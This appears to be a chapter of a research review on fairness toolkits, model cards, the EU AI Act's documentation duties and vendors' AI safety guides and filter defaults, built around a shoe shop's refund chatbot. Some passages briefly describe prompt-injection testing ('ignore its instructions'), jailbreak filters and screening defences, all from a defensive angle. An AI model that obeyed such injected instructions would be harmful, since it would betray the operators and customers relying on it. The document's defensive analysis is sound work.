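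In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues took structural engineering as their model. Through 14 interviews and 27 workshops, they worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist that teams could adapt. Participants marked items as easy or difficult, suggested changes, and reacted to storyboards of how a team might use the list well or badly.

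The checklist covers an AI system from the first idea to changes after launch. It has no pass mark. Under an early item, the team must consider several types of harm, including unfair allocation, stereotyping and poor service, and weigh the benefits for some groups against the harms to others. Under a later item, the team must seek the views of affected groups and outside experts. A bank team using the checklist would have to discuss whom its lending model might harm before calculating an approval rate.

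Some participants still worried that a procedure would produce "really procedural understandings of fairness", as one put it. Another recalled colleagues who had ticked off every item on a security checklist and wrongly assumed they were secure. Others expected teams to game any numerical target.

Most participants still liked the idea of a checklist, largely because of how their companies worked. Fairness problems came to light when an engineer happened to notice them, and anyone who raised one risked being seen as a troublemaker. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel". They hoped an official checklist would make raising concerns part of the job. The checklist was still being designed, and Madaio and colleagues did not test whether it made any product fairer.

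*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a 2024 study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, since a general-purpose list may lack the detail they need. According to Deng and colleagues' review, data scientists and product managers in the study customised the items and built them into their existing tools and routines. Earlier researchers had rarely found fairness checklists in daily use. Adapting an item forces a team to work out what it means for their product, which is harder to do thoughtlessly than running a metric, but customising the list also lets them remove awkward items.

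Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a practical guide for designers and product teams, provides the most direct evidence that a vendor's advice can help people notice more risks. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yildirim and colleagues in which practitioners credited the guidebook with revealing risks to customers that they had overlooked. The practitioners may have been wrong about what changed their minds, but they could at least identify risks they had missed.

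The guidebook and the checklist give developers questions to work through, while a toolkit gives them a number. That may be why there is stronger evidence of wider attention with the guidebook and of shallow use with toolkits. The guidebook's success doesn't rule out the claim that packaged features narrow developers' attention. If a vendor publishes both a guide and a toolkit, the guide could lead developers to consider more issues while the toolkit lets them stop looking too early.

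### The toolkit or the employer

A practitioner who runs every metric and stops there may do so because the toolkit encourages it, or because their employer allows no time for anything else. The toolkit's makers can address the first cause with better examples and warnings, but a better toolkit will change little if the employer is responsible. Balayn and colleagues note that users do not always seem to take in the warnings Fairlearn already contains.

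There is plenty of evidence that employers hinder fairness work. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants said, "I get paid to go fast." Another said that an overloaded team first drops whatever is not an official process. In the 2022 survey by Deng and colleagues, only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The 2026 reviewers found that start-ups struggled even more than large companies to support this work, so small firms that build on other companies' models may struggle too.

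A toolkit's effect also depends on who uses it. Balayn and colleagues found that the ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines all judged their choices against the specific use case. Half of those who had learned about fairness metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without reflecting on what the metrics meant. People who sought out such contact may already have been more thoughtful, but if the contact helped, a company could arrange more of it.

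Balayn and colleagues saw no notable difference between Fairlearn users and AIF360 users in how they thought about harms. They take the variation among users of the same toolkit as a sign that deeper factors shape these views. The toolkits could still have an influence, however. Both are packages of metrics, and if such packages encourage people to reduce fairness to metrics, both toolkits would have that effect and comparing them would not detect it.

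The best evidence against the toolkits is that five practitioners changed their tutoring models to suit the software, with no manager in the session to demand it. They had limited time, and some participants said they would look for an equally quick solution at work, so the habit may have come from their jobs. Even so, they changed to the type of model the toolkits supported best. It seems likely that toolkits influence which problem people solve, and that employers largely determine whether anyone has time to question it.

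A large company could test the separate effects of fairness toolkits and protected time by giving some teams a toolkit, some protected time for fairness work, some both and the rest neither, then comparing what the teams worried about and what they built. None of the studies described here did this.

### Few tests of whether the tools work

Researchers have mostly tested responsible-AI tools for ease of use. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications on the evaluation of 27 tools, including software toolkits, workshop guides and documentation templates. It distinguishes usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using the tool causes the desired change in a real setting).

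Only four of the 37 publications addressed effectiveness directly, and only two of those studied it. Both examined what they called the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third publication claimed that the tool was effective, and the fourth noted only that usability measures capture part of what makes a project succeed. Ten of the 27 tools were software toolkits, and Berman and colleagues identified no study that focused on whether any of those was effective.

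In the typical evaluation, as in the sessions with the 11 practitioners, one person works alone with a toolkit and a public dataset, often of US census records or criminal risk scores. Researchers frequently recruit through their own contacts, and some recruit only from their own company or from computer science students. In one study, each participant played their team's decision-maker and reviewed a colleague's analysis. In a real company, the colleague might argue back, and someone more senior might overrule them both.

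Good usability results can be misleading. Berman and colleagues point out that practitioners may find a tool easy to use without changing their behaviour or their product, and that ease of use may lead them to trust it too much. They cite a study comparing an automated tool with an interactive one, which found that automation made people more efficient but might leave them with a poorer understanding because they explored less. Packaged content filters could involve the same trade-off, since developers like them for how little effort they take.

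Berman and colleagues chose their 27 tools for variety from an initial list of 243, so the sample cannot give an exact rate for the whole field. They also looked only at public documents. Companies may have run better unpublished tests, but those would not help a small company choose a toolkit. All three authors work in industry research, and they acknowledge that toolkit makers are often short of money and access to practitioners.

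They suggest learning from education, where researchers regularly test new teaching methods even though pupils change classes and teachers go on strike. The US Department of Education runs a clearinghouse that rates the quality of such studies. A similar test of a fairness toolkit would compare lending teams that use it with teams that don't, and count the creditworthy applicants each team's model rejected.

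## Model cards, datasheets and the EU's documentation form

A documentation template gives developers headings to write under, rather than the number they get from a fairness toolkit. The two best-known templates are the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. Both began as voluntary proposals. Since August 2025, the European Union has required many model vendors to give certain information to developers who build on their models. A code of practice for vendors includes a form for recording this information.

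### What the templates cover

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the datasheet because machine-learning researchers had no standard way to document data, even though a model can reproduce or amplify the biases in the data it learns from. Suppose the shoe shop with the refund chatbot wants to train its model further on 20,000 old conversations between customers and staff. A datasheet has questions in seven areas, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The shop's programmers might answer them like this:

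| Area | What the programmers might write |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Staff kept the conversations to settle disputes |
| Composition | 20,000 conversations, nearly all in English, some with names and addresses |
| Collection process | The website saved every chat, and nobody told customers that the shop might train software on them |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | A script removed card numbers, and a temporary worker marked each refund as correct or mistaken |
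| Uses | Suitable for routine refunds, unsuitable for suspected fraud, which staff handled by phone |
| Distribution | Shop employees only |
| Maintenance | One named programmer deletes a customer's chats on request |

Writing the answers is supposed to make people notice problems. A programmer who has to fill in "uses" may realise that the chatbot will never have seen a case of suspected fraud. The next programmer should then be able to learn about the gap by reading the answers instead of going through 20,000 conversations. *Datasheets for Datasets* lists helping readers choose more suitable data as one of its aims.

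Model cards apply the same idea to models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sections in a full model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The training section describes the data and settings that produced the model, and the evaluation section gives its test results. The uses section covers what the model is for and what it is unsuitable for, and the limitations section covers its weaknesses and biases. The other three give the carbon emissions from training, a reference for citing the model, and instructions for getting started.

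The sections on uses and limitations are the most likely to make a writer think about failure. They were also the hardest to write, according to Hugging Face's research with users.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In 2021, Boyd compared machine-learning engineers who worked with a datasheet to those who worked without one, and concluded that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. *Right the docs* (2023) cites the study in its work on voice datasets. Boyd's comparison is better evidence of how datasheets affect their readers than any count of finished datasheets.

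Developers who notice and understand a problem may still not act on it. An engineer who learns that the shop's conversations are nearly all in English might test the chatbot in Spanish, or might make a note and carry on because the launch is on Monday. Many practitioners only skim documentation at work, so they may miss the problem altogether.

### What 32,000 model cards left out

Liang and colleagues studied how writers use a template when they don't have to complete it. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used software to search the cards for keywords that marked each section.

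| Section | Share of all cards | Share of the top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most model card writers described how they had built the model but left out its limitations. This gap was growing, as the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell.

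These figures probably overstate how often people saw the "limitations" heading and left the section blank. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that Hugging Face displays each model's README, the general notes that programmers attach to their code, under the label "Model Card". Some of the 32,111 cards may therefore be ordinary notes by people who never looked at the template.

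A completed section could still contain little useful information. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. A developer who reads such a disclaimer knows to be careful but not what might go wrong. Across all the cards, 58.2% of the completed uses sections described what the model was for, and only 8.1% discussed uses to avoid.

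The best evidence of form-filling comes from the section on environmental impact. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 (84.8%) contained text that matched the template of one of two automated model-building tools, which write part of the card. Excluding those cards, 97 had the section, or 0.3% of the total. Liang and colleagues welcome the tools because using them may make developers more aware of emissions. That could be true of developers who read the section, but the tools add it whether or not anyone reads it.

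### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a better card changes how much people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was around 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. The control group was 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

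The analysis, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the models with new cards:

effect = (new-card models after − before) − (control models after − before)

This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both groups, such as a general rise in traffic to the site. Liang and colleagues had first divided each model's downloads by its earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

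In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the control group, so the new cards had essentially no effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the control group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control group was measured over the same holiday. The batch that showed an effect had only 16 models, so the result needs repeating.

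Even a reliable rise in downloads would show little about safety, because a developer might choose a model whose card explained when to avoid it or one whose card had sample code that worked. The experiment did not record whether anyone read the limitations or used the model differently as a result.

### Newer measurements

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how to work out why the model produces a particular output. The figure for evaluation is far above the 15.4% that Liang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different samples and definitions, so the difference may not be a real improvement. Technical details remain easier to find than some of the information a developer needs to judge a model's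 risks.

A developer who builds on a commercial model depends on the company behind it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores such companies on 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

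The 2024 and 2025 results behind that fall are not directly comparable. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. All 14 companies in the index submitted their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six of the 13. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions from training its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

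The breakdown by subject is more important for downstream developers. Companies averaged 75% of the points for downstream mitigations, which include built-in or recommended defences against attacks and guidance on responsible use. They averaged only 32% in the risks category, which covers the risks they considered and how they tested for them. Google scored 100% on downstream mitigations and 20% on risks, and the French company Mistral scored 80% and 0%.

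This imbalance could encourage the narrow view of safety that the narrowing claim describes, because developers receive more information about protections than about dangers. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. One of the five risk indicators requires a company to publish code and prompts that let outsiders repeat its tests, which is much more work than publishing a guide. The index also measures what companies disclose and has no data on what developers conclude from it.

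Wan and colleagues found even less information about training data. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for data properties, which include the data's size, languages and subjects. Boyd's result is encouraging for engineers who have a datasheet, but the shop's programmers will seldom get that kind of information about a vendor's model.

### What the EU requires vendors to pass on

The EU's AI Act makes part of this documentation a legal requirement for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other products. Article 53(1), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, sets separate requirements for two audiences. Under point (a), providers must prepare technical documentation, including the model's evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. Under point (b),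 they must make information available to "downstream providers", the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The shoe shop would be one if it sold to customers in the EU.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that point (b) is meant to help downstream providers understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal obligations. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and information about the training data. The list does not include limitations, test results or safety measures.

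Vendors can meet these obligations by following the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts. Signatories promise to document all the information listed in the *Model Documentation Form*, though they may use another format. They must keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Each field in the form has boxes showing whether the information is for downstream providers, the Commission's AI Office or national authorities.

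| Information | Downstream developers | Regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses, and suitable or unsuitable types of system | Yes | Yes |
| Types and sources of training data, and how the vendor processed it | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration, required hardware and software | Yes | No |
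| Number of parameters | Range | Exact number for the AI Office, range for national authorities |
| How the vendor obtained and selected its data | No | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources and biases | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for the main design choices | No | Yes |
| Training time, computing power and energy | No | Yes |

Most of the information developers receive helps them connect the model to their product. The shop's programmers would learn how long a message the model can accept and whether they need special hardware, but not what the vendor did about bias in the training data. Regulators see the vendor's description of that work only if they ask for it, so a vendor could write 200 words on bias that nobody outside the company reads. The Open Data Institute argues in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that people need information about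 the aspects of development that most affect the real world, many of which concern data. The form makes much of that information available only to regulators.

The fields on uses could lead a developer to think about failure, but vendors may describe either the uses they intend or the uses they restrict. They may likewise describe either the types of system the model suits or the types it doesn't. A vendor could therefore complete the field on uses by entering "customer support", without mentioning that the model tends to give in when a customer keeps insisting on a refund.

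Under the Code, vendors must give developers who ask any additional information they need to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to their product. Vendors normally have 14 days to reply and may protect trade secrets. The shop's programmers could ask how often the model promises refunds it has no authority to give, but only if they already suspected that it does. A good limitations section is meant to cover problems developers haven't thought of.

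The Code also exempts qualifying free and open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models, so many of the sparse model cards on Hugging Face will probably stay sparse. Vendors of models with systemic risk have further documentation duties under a separate chapter on safety and security.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates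 models had only 36 staff at the end of July.

The AI Office sent vendors its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Downstream providers can also take part in enforcement through a channel the Commission has opened for complaints about a vendor's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. The shop's programmers can use this channel if their vendor ignores them.

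One purpose of the vendor's documentation is to help developers meet their own obligations, so developers whose obligations have been delayed have less reason to use it for now. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

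### Wider thinking or form-filling

The transparency index provides some evidence that companies disclose more when given a fixed list of questions. For the first edition in 2023, the researchers gathered what companies had already published. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports covering all 100 indicators. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and some set up internal processes to prepare the reports. For three companies, the new disclosures accounted for about half their points.

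Those companies had volunteered, so their behaviour is a limited guide to how companies would respond to a compulsory form. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to submit reports. One that declined said its team was too busy. A legal duty could keep such companies from dropping out. Companies that signed the EU Code score slightly higher on the index, mostly because they disclose more about downstream matters such as usage policies, but companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's lead researchers, vice-chaired the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter, so the index is not a fully independent check on the Code.

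More disclosure also doesn't mean that anyone at the company thought differently about safety. The automated environmental sections on Hugging Face show that a field can be filled in without any thought from the developer. A vendor's legal department could complete the EU form without consulting the people who test the model. Apple's unverified privacy labels raise a similar concern. The AI Office can at least demand documents and evaluate models, but a vendor may doubt that such a small staff will check the answers.

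Deng and colleagues conclude that regulators should prioritize substantive accountability over procedural compliance. They also think that the expectation of regulation can lead companies to build their capacity for this work. The EU form could encourage both procedural compliance and greater capacity. For example, a vendor that expects questions from the AI Office might hire people to examine its training data, while its customers receive a document about file formats and software versions.

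For this reason, the form seems likely to improve vendors' records more than it broadens downstream developers' idea of safety. It doesn't much support the narrowing claim either, because none of its fields concerns content filters, so developers who read it would have no particular reason to equate safety with them. The more likely danger is that developers take a completed form as a sign that someone has dealt with safety, even though the form contains little about how the model fails.

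Boyd's finding suggests adding a field for known failures to the form and sending that field to developers. Researchers could give some programmers the current form and others the longer one, then ask both groups to plan tests for a refund chatbot. If those with the longer form were more likely to test whether the chatbot gives in to an insistent customer, the extra field would have changed what they do as well as what they notice.

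## What model vendors' safety guides say and which settings they leave on

The EU's form has no field for content filters, so developers are more likely to learn about filters from the safety guides that vendors publish with their models. Developers who read a guide that covered little besides filtering could easily conclude that safety means filtering. The guides from OpenAI and Google cover much more, but they make some safety measures far easier to adopt than others.

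### OpenAI's ten headings

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a short guide for developers who build on the company's models, had ten headings in August 2026. Under the first, OpenAI recommends its Moderation API, a free service that scores text for harmful content. The other nine cover topics other than content filtering: adversarial testing (trying to break your own application), human review, prompt writing, knowing who your users are, limiting what they can type, letting them report problems, communicating the model's limitations, sending OpenAI an identifier for each user, and revoking stolen access keys.

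Several of OpenAI's suggestions would help the shoe shop with its refund chatbot. Its advice on adversarial testing includes checking whether the application goes off topic and whether someone can redirect it by telling it to ignore its instructions. Its advice on limiting input and output includes sending a customer to the best existing support article instead of writing a new answer. A chatbot that did this for questions about the returns deadline could not give customers a made-up deadline.

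The guide's text is therefore evidence against the narrowing claim, at least for developers who read past the first heading. However, OpenAI gives little help with the harder tasks. It recommends that a person review outputs wherever possible and be able to see the source material, but it doesn't explain how a shop with three customer service staff could review 500 replies a day.

The guide's only code sample is for safety identifiers. The developer attaches a code to each request, such as a scrambled version of the customer's email address, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person. OpenAI says this makes one customer's misuse less likely to disrupt the whole organisation's access. The identifier might help the shop deal with an abusive customer, but not with one the chatbot has wrongly refused.

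If developers mostly do what comes with sample code, this guide would encourage them to keep track of users more than to filter content. Logins, input limits and key revocation also mostly address misuse. A developer could conclude that safety means protecting the system from bad users, which is also a narrow view, but not the one the narrowing claim predicts.

### Google's four steps

Google's safety guidance for the Gemini API divides the work into four steps: understanding the application's risks, making adjustments, testing, and monitoring the application in use. Google advises developers to repeat the adjustments and tests until the application performs well enough.

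Developers should estimate how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. Google suggests starting with research on users and others the application might affect, such as by interviewing them or watching how people use similar products. An app that writes factual essays needs more care over misinformation than one that writes fiction. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that can spend a shop's money needs more care over refund decisions than one that only recommends shoes.

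Google describes several adjustments, including filters. Developers can also restrict users to a list of safe prompts, limit how many queries each user may send, or give the model a narrower task. For example, an application could expand on the user's outline of an email reply instead of writing the reply from scratch.

Google recommends choosing measures that reflect how the application could be unsafe, and setting minimum acceptable results before testing. Suppose the shop decides that its chatbot may wrongly refuse at most 1% of valid refund requests. The staff test it on 300 old requests they know were valid, and it refuses nine, or 3%. The chatbot fails the test, although programmers who had set no limit might have been pleased with 97%. A content filter would probably not have flagged any of the nine refusals, because they were polite.

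Google also warns developers not to rely too much on off-the-shelf tests, since they will probably need to build their own test data. This is close to a direct warning against the habit the narrowing claim describes. Still, the guidance refers readers to the separate page on filter settings three times. It promotes one other ready-made feature, Grounding with Google Search, which connects the model to web results to reduce factual errors, but web results can't show the chatbot whether a customer's parcel has arrived back at the warehouse.

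### What developers can switch on and what they must work out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spreads its advice over several pages. *API Safeguards Tools* arranges suggestions in tiers, from storing an ID with each request to setting up a human review system. Anthropic offers extra safety filters for free, but developers have to write to the company to find out how to enable them. *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* covers attempts to make the model ignore its instructions and includes prompts that developers can copy. One of these prompts is for a smaller model that screens each message before the main model reads it.

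The relevant pages from Microsoft and from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS's *Create your guardrail*, are mostly descriptions of ready-made features.

The table below sorts the recommendations into packaged features, procedures and advice, according to how much help they come with. Procedures include steps, specific options or sample text. Advice gives a goal and leaves most of the method to the developer.

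| Vendor | Packaged feature | Procedure with instructions | Advice without much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Moderation API; safety identifiers | Requiring logins; limiting inputs and outputs; revoking exposed keys | Adversarial testing; human review; prompt writing; a channel for reporting problems; communicating limitations |
| Google | Adjustable filters; Grounding with Google Search | Measuring safety against limits set in advance; choosing data for adversarial tests; handling harmful inputs and outputs | Researching users; deciding which risks matter most; tuning the model; narrowing the task; monitoring |
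| Anthropic (safeguards page and jailbreak page) | Extra safety filters, on request | Screening messages with a second model; separating outside text from instructions | Human review; warning or suspending repeat offenders; limiting the model's access to data and actions |
| Microsoft | Filters for four kinds of harm; checks for attacks and protected material | Sending a test prompt to confirm that the filters work | Testing in the application's own language and setting |
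| AWS | Filters for harmful content, chosen words and personal information; checks against source documents, banned topics and written rules | Adding at least one filter and a message for blocked content | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, OpenAI's section on adversarial testing includes two sample questions, which some readers might count as instructions. The Microsoft and AWS pages are reference pages for particular features, so their lack of broader advice doesn't mean that either company ignores other aspects of safety.

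The packaged features mostly work on text, while much of the advice requires knowledge of the business. Wong and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ethics toolkits. In Microsoft's suggested test, for example, a developer sends a prompt that should trigger the filter and looks for an error. The error confirms that the filter is on, but the test doesn't check how the system handles refunds.

AWS's features are the main exception, because some of them check for more than harmful content. The company's "automated reasoning checks" compare a model's replies with rules the developer writes in ordinary language. AWS gives the example of a customer service chatbot that may recommend only products in stock. The shoe shop could write a rule that customers cannot return sale items after 14 days, and the check could catch a reply that contradicted it.

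Someone at the shop would still have to write the rule correctly. But AWS's list includes factual accuracy and company policy, so packaged features don't have to narrow the idea of safety that developers learn from them. Their effect may depend on what the vendor includes and how much of it developers use. AWS requires only one filter in each guardrail, so a hurried programmer could use only the ready-made profanity list.

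### What Gemini's filters cover

Google's adjustable filters cover four kinds of harmful content: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. By October 2026, the company had added a fifth category for jailbreaks, which it defines as prompts designed to bypass safety filters.

The developer chooses a threshold for each category, such as harassment. "Block most" stops content that the filter gives a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" stops medium and high, and "Block few" stops only high. A blocked request returns an error without the blocked text, so the developer must decide what the customer sees instead.

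Some protections stay on regardless of the developer's settings. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a page for users of its app-development platform Firebase, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that Gemini models always guard against. Another fixed filter blocks replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as national ID or financial account numbers. Google doesn't mention home addresses there, so the shop shouldn't assume this filter would stop the chatbot from giving one customer's address to another.

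A category's name may also not show what the category covers. In July 2024, Google described hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". By October 2026, the description had changed to content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. A chatbot reply that called a customer an idiot would fit the older description but not the newer one, although it might still count as harassment. Google may have changed only the description, not the filter.

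Microsoft's filters could also let a chatbot insult a customer. Their default threshold is medium severity, and Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate. Measured detection rates, which a later section covers, are a better guide to what filters catch than vendors' descriptions.

### From "Block some" to "Off"

In July 2024, Google listed the default for all four categories as "Block some". By November 2025, it listed "Block none" for newer stable models. A copy of an older Google page hosted by Apidog suggests that this change began with two updated versions of Gemini 1.5. By October 2026, the default was "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

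Under both "Block none" and "Off", only the fixed protections block anything. With "Block none", the filter still rates each reply and sends the ratings to the developer, but with "Off" it sends none. With "Block none" as the default, a shop that had never changed its settings could have used the ratings to notice that its chatbot was getting ruder, whereas with "Off" it would have to turn the ratings on first.

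The default depends on the model, so developers could lose their filters without changing any safety setting. Suppose the shop launched its chatbot in July 2024 on Gemini 1.5 Flash and later switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash by editing the model's name in its code. According to Google's documentation, the default would have changed from "Block some" to blocking nothing.

Google attributes its current default to the model's inherent safety and says the model's normal behaviour covers most use cases, but it gives no test results to support either claim. The choice is still plausible, because filters can block harmless text. The sample code in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a page for Google Cloud customers, prompts Gemini to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With the strictest thresholds, the harassment filter blocks the reply in the sample output,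 even though the remarks aren't aimed at a person.

Other Google pages give developers more reason to use filters. On the Firebase page, Google warns that Gemini models can still generate harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them, and recommends combining filters with clear instructions to the model. Developers who read only the Firebase page might switch on filters that they might have left off if they had read only the settings page.

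Between 2024 and 2026, Google switched its safety filters from on by default to off by default, but barely changed its advice about the default. In 2024 it told developers that the default settings would suit most use cases and that they should adjust them only if their application consistently required it. In 2026 it gave nearly the same advice about leaving the filters off. Developers who treat defaults as recommendations would have concluded in 2024 that most applications need these filters, and the opposite in 2026.

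The reversal could help researchers test both the narrowing claim and its rival. If default filters narrow developers' idea of safety, developers who started with Gemini after the reversal should name a wider range of hazards than those who started before it. If default filters mainly protect users from careless developers, products whose developers never touched the settings should have become more offensive after the reversal. The models also improved over the same period, which could have offset that increase, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the filters from that of the models.

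### Different defaults on different pages

Developers who checked more than one Google page could find conflicting defaults.

| Date of page | Documentation | Stated default |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Gemini API | Block some |
| March and May 2025 | Firebase, in English | Blocks medium and high probability |
| November 2025 | Gemini API | Block none for newer stable models, but another passage has medium and above blocked |
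| June 2026 | Google Cloud | Off from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a later list marks "medium and above" as the default |
| October 2026 | Gemini API | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| October 2026 | Firebase, in English | None stated |
| October 2026 | Firebase, in Korean | Blocks medium and high probability |

In May 2025, Google's *Understand and use safety settings* told Firebase developers that, by default, the filters blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google had given the same default in March, and neither page made an exception for newer models. By October 2026, the English version no longer gave a default, but the Korean version, *안전 설정 이해 및 사용하기*, still gave the old one.

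The Korean page doesn't name particular models, but every model the English page lists as supported is Gemini 2.5 or later, and the settings page gives the default for those models as "Off". The Korean page is probably an old translation that nobody updated. A developer who relied on it could launch a chatbot believing its filters were on when they were off.

A developer cannot tell from the pages what Google's servers actually do, but can find out more by sending a prompt that should trigger a filter, as Microsoft suggests for its own filters. If the filter blocks the prompt, the developer gets an error with a code that gives the reason, whereas a refusal from the model itself comes back as an ordinary reply.

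### Testing in the chat product

A developer might judge how cautious a model is by trying it in the vendor's chat product, which takes no programming. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the chat products with the APIs in *Dual Standards*. They wrote 100 statements on sensitive subjects, with 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as violence and drugs. During one week of October 2025, they sent every statement, with the same opening instruction, to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both the API and the chat website, and collected 400 replies.

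They then used an automated classifier, which labelled 82% of the chat replies and 58% of the API replies as moderated. These averages combine opposite results for the two companies, and the human judges saw almost no difference.

| Model | Classifier, chat | Classifier, API | Human judges, chat | Human judges, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (ChatGPT) | 86% | 26% | 60% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 89% | 57% | 55% |

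The human judges were two of the researchers, who worked together. Lipphardt and colleagues also had two AI models compare each pair of replies. Both models rated the chat products as more moderated overall, but their rates differed widely. For ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the chat reply as more moderated in 18% of pairs and the API reply as more moderated in 13%. Claude Haiku's figures were 78% and 5%.

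The classifier may have been responding partly to the length of the replies. ChatGPT's replies averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's averaged 1,746 on the website and 2,333 through the API. For both products, the classifier found more moderation in the longer set of replies, which had more room for warnings. The study also included no harmless statements for comparison, so it can't show how often the classifier would flag an ordinary answer. The 24-point gap is weak evidence that chat products are generally more cautious.

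Even so, a developer who tests only in the chat product could draw the wrong conclusion. The shop's programmers might paste abusive messages into ChatGPT, get careful replies and assume that their chatbot will be just as careful. They would be badly mistaken about GPT-5 if the classifier is right. Even if the human judges are right and the assumption roughly holds for these subjects, the programmers would still know nothing about how their chatbot handles refunds, because ChatGPT has neither the shop's instructions nor access to its orders and payments.

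Lipphardt and colleagues did not change the Gemini API's safety settings, and Google's documentation from the following month listed a default that blocked nothing for newer stable models. The human judges still found moderation in 55% of Gemini's API replies. Much of that moderation presumably came from the model itself, which gives some support to the claim of inherent safety, Google's reason for turning its filters off. But the test statements were openly sensitive, which is the easiest kind for a model to recognise.

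### The refund chatbot under two guides

The shop's programmers could compare the chatbot's possible failures with OpenAI's and Google's filter categories. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* lists 13 categories, all forms of harassment, hate, sexual content, illicit behaviour, self-harm or violence.

| Failure | Gemini filter | OpenAI moderation category | Other advice that could help |
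|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a customer | Harassment | Harassment | Prompts that control tone |
| Reveals another customer's address | No adjustable category | None | Adversarial testing |
| Promises a refund that the policy forbids | None | None | Human review; replies from existing support articles |
| Refuses a refund that the shop owes | None | None | Tests with typical requests; a way to report problems |
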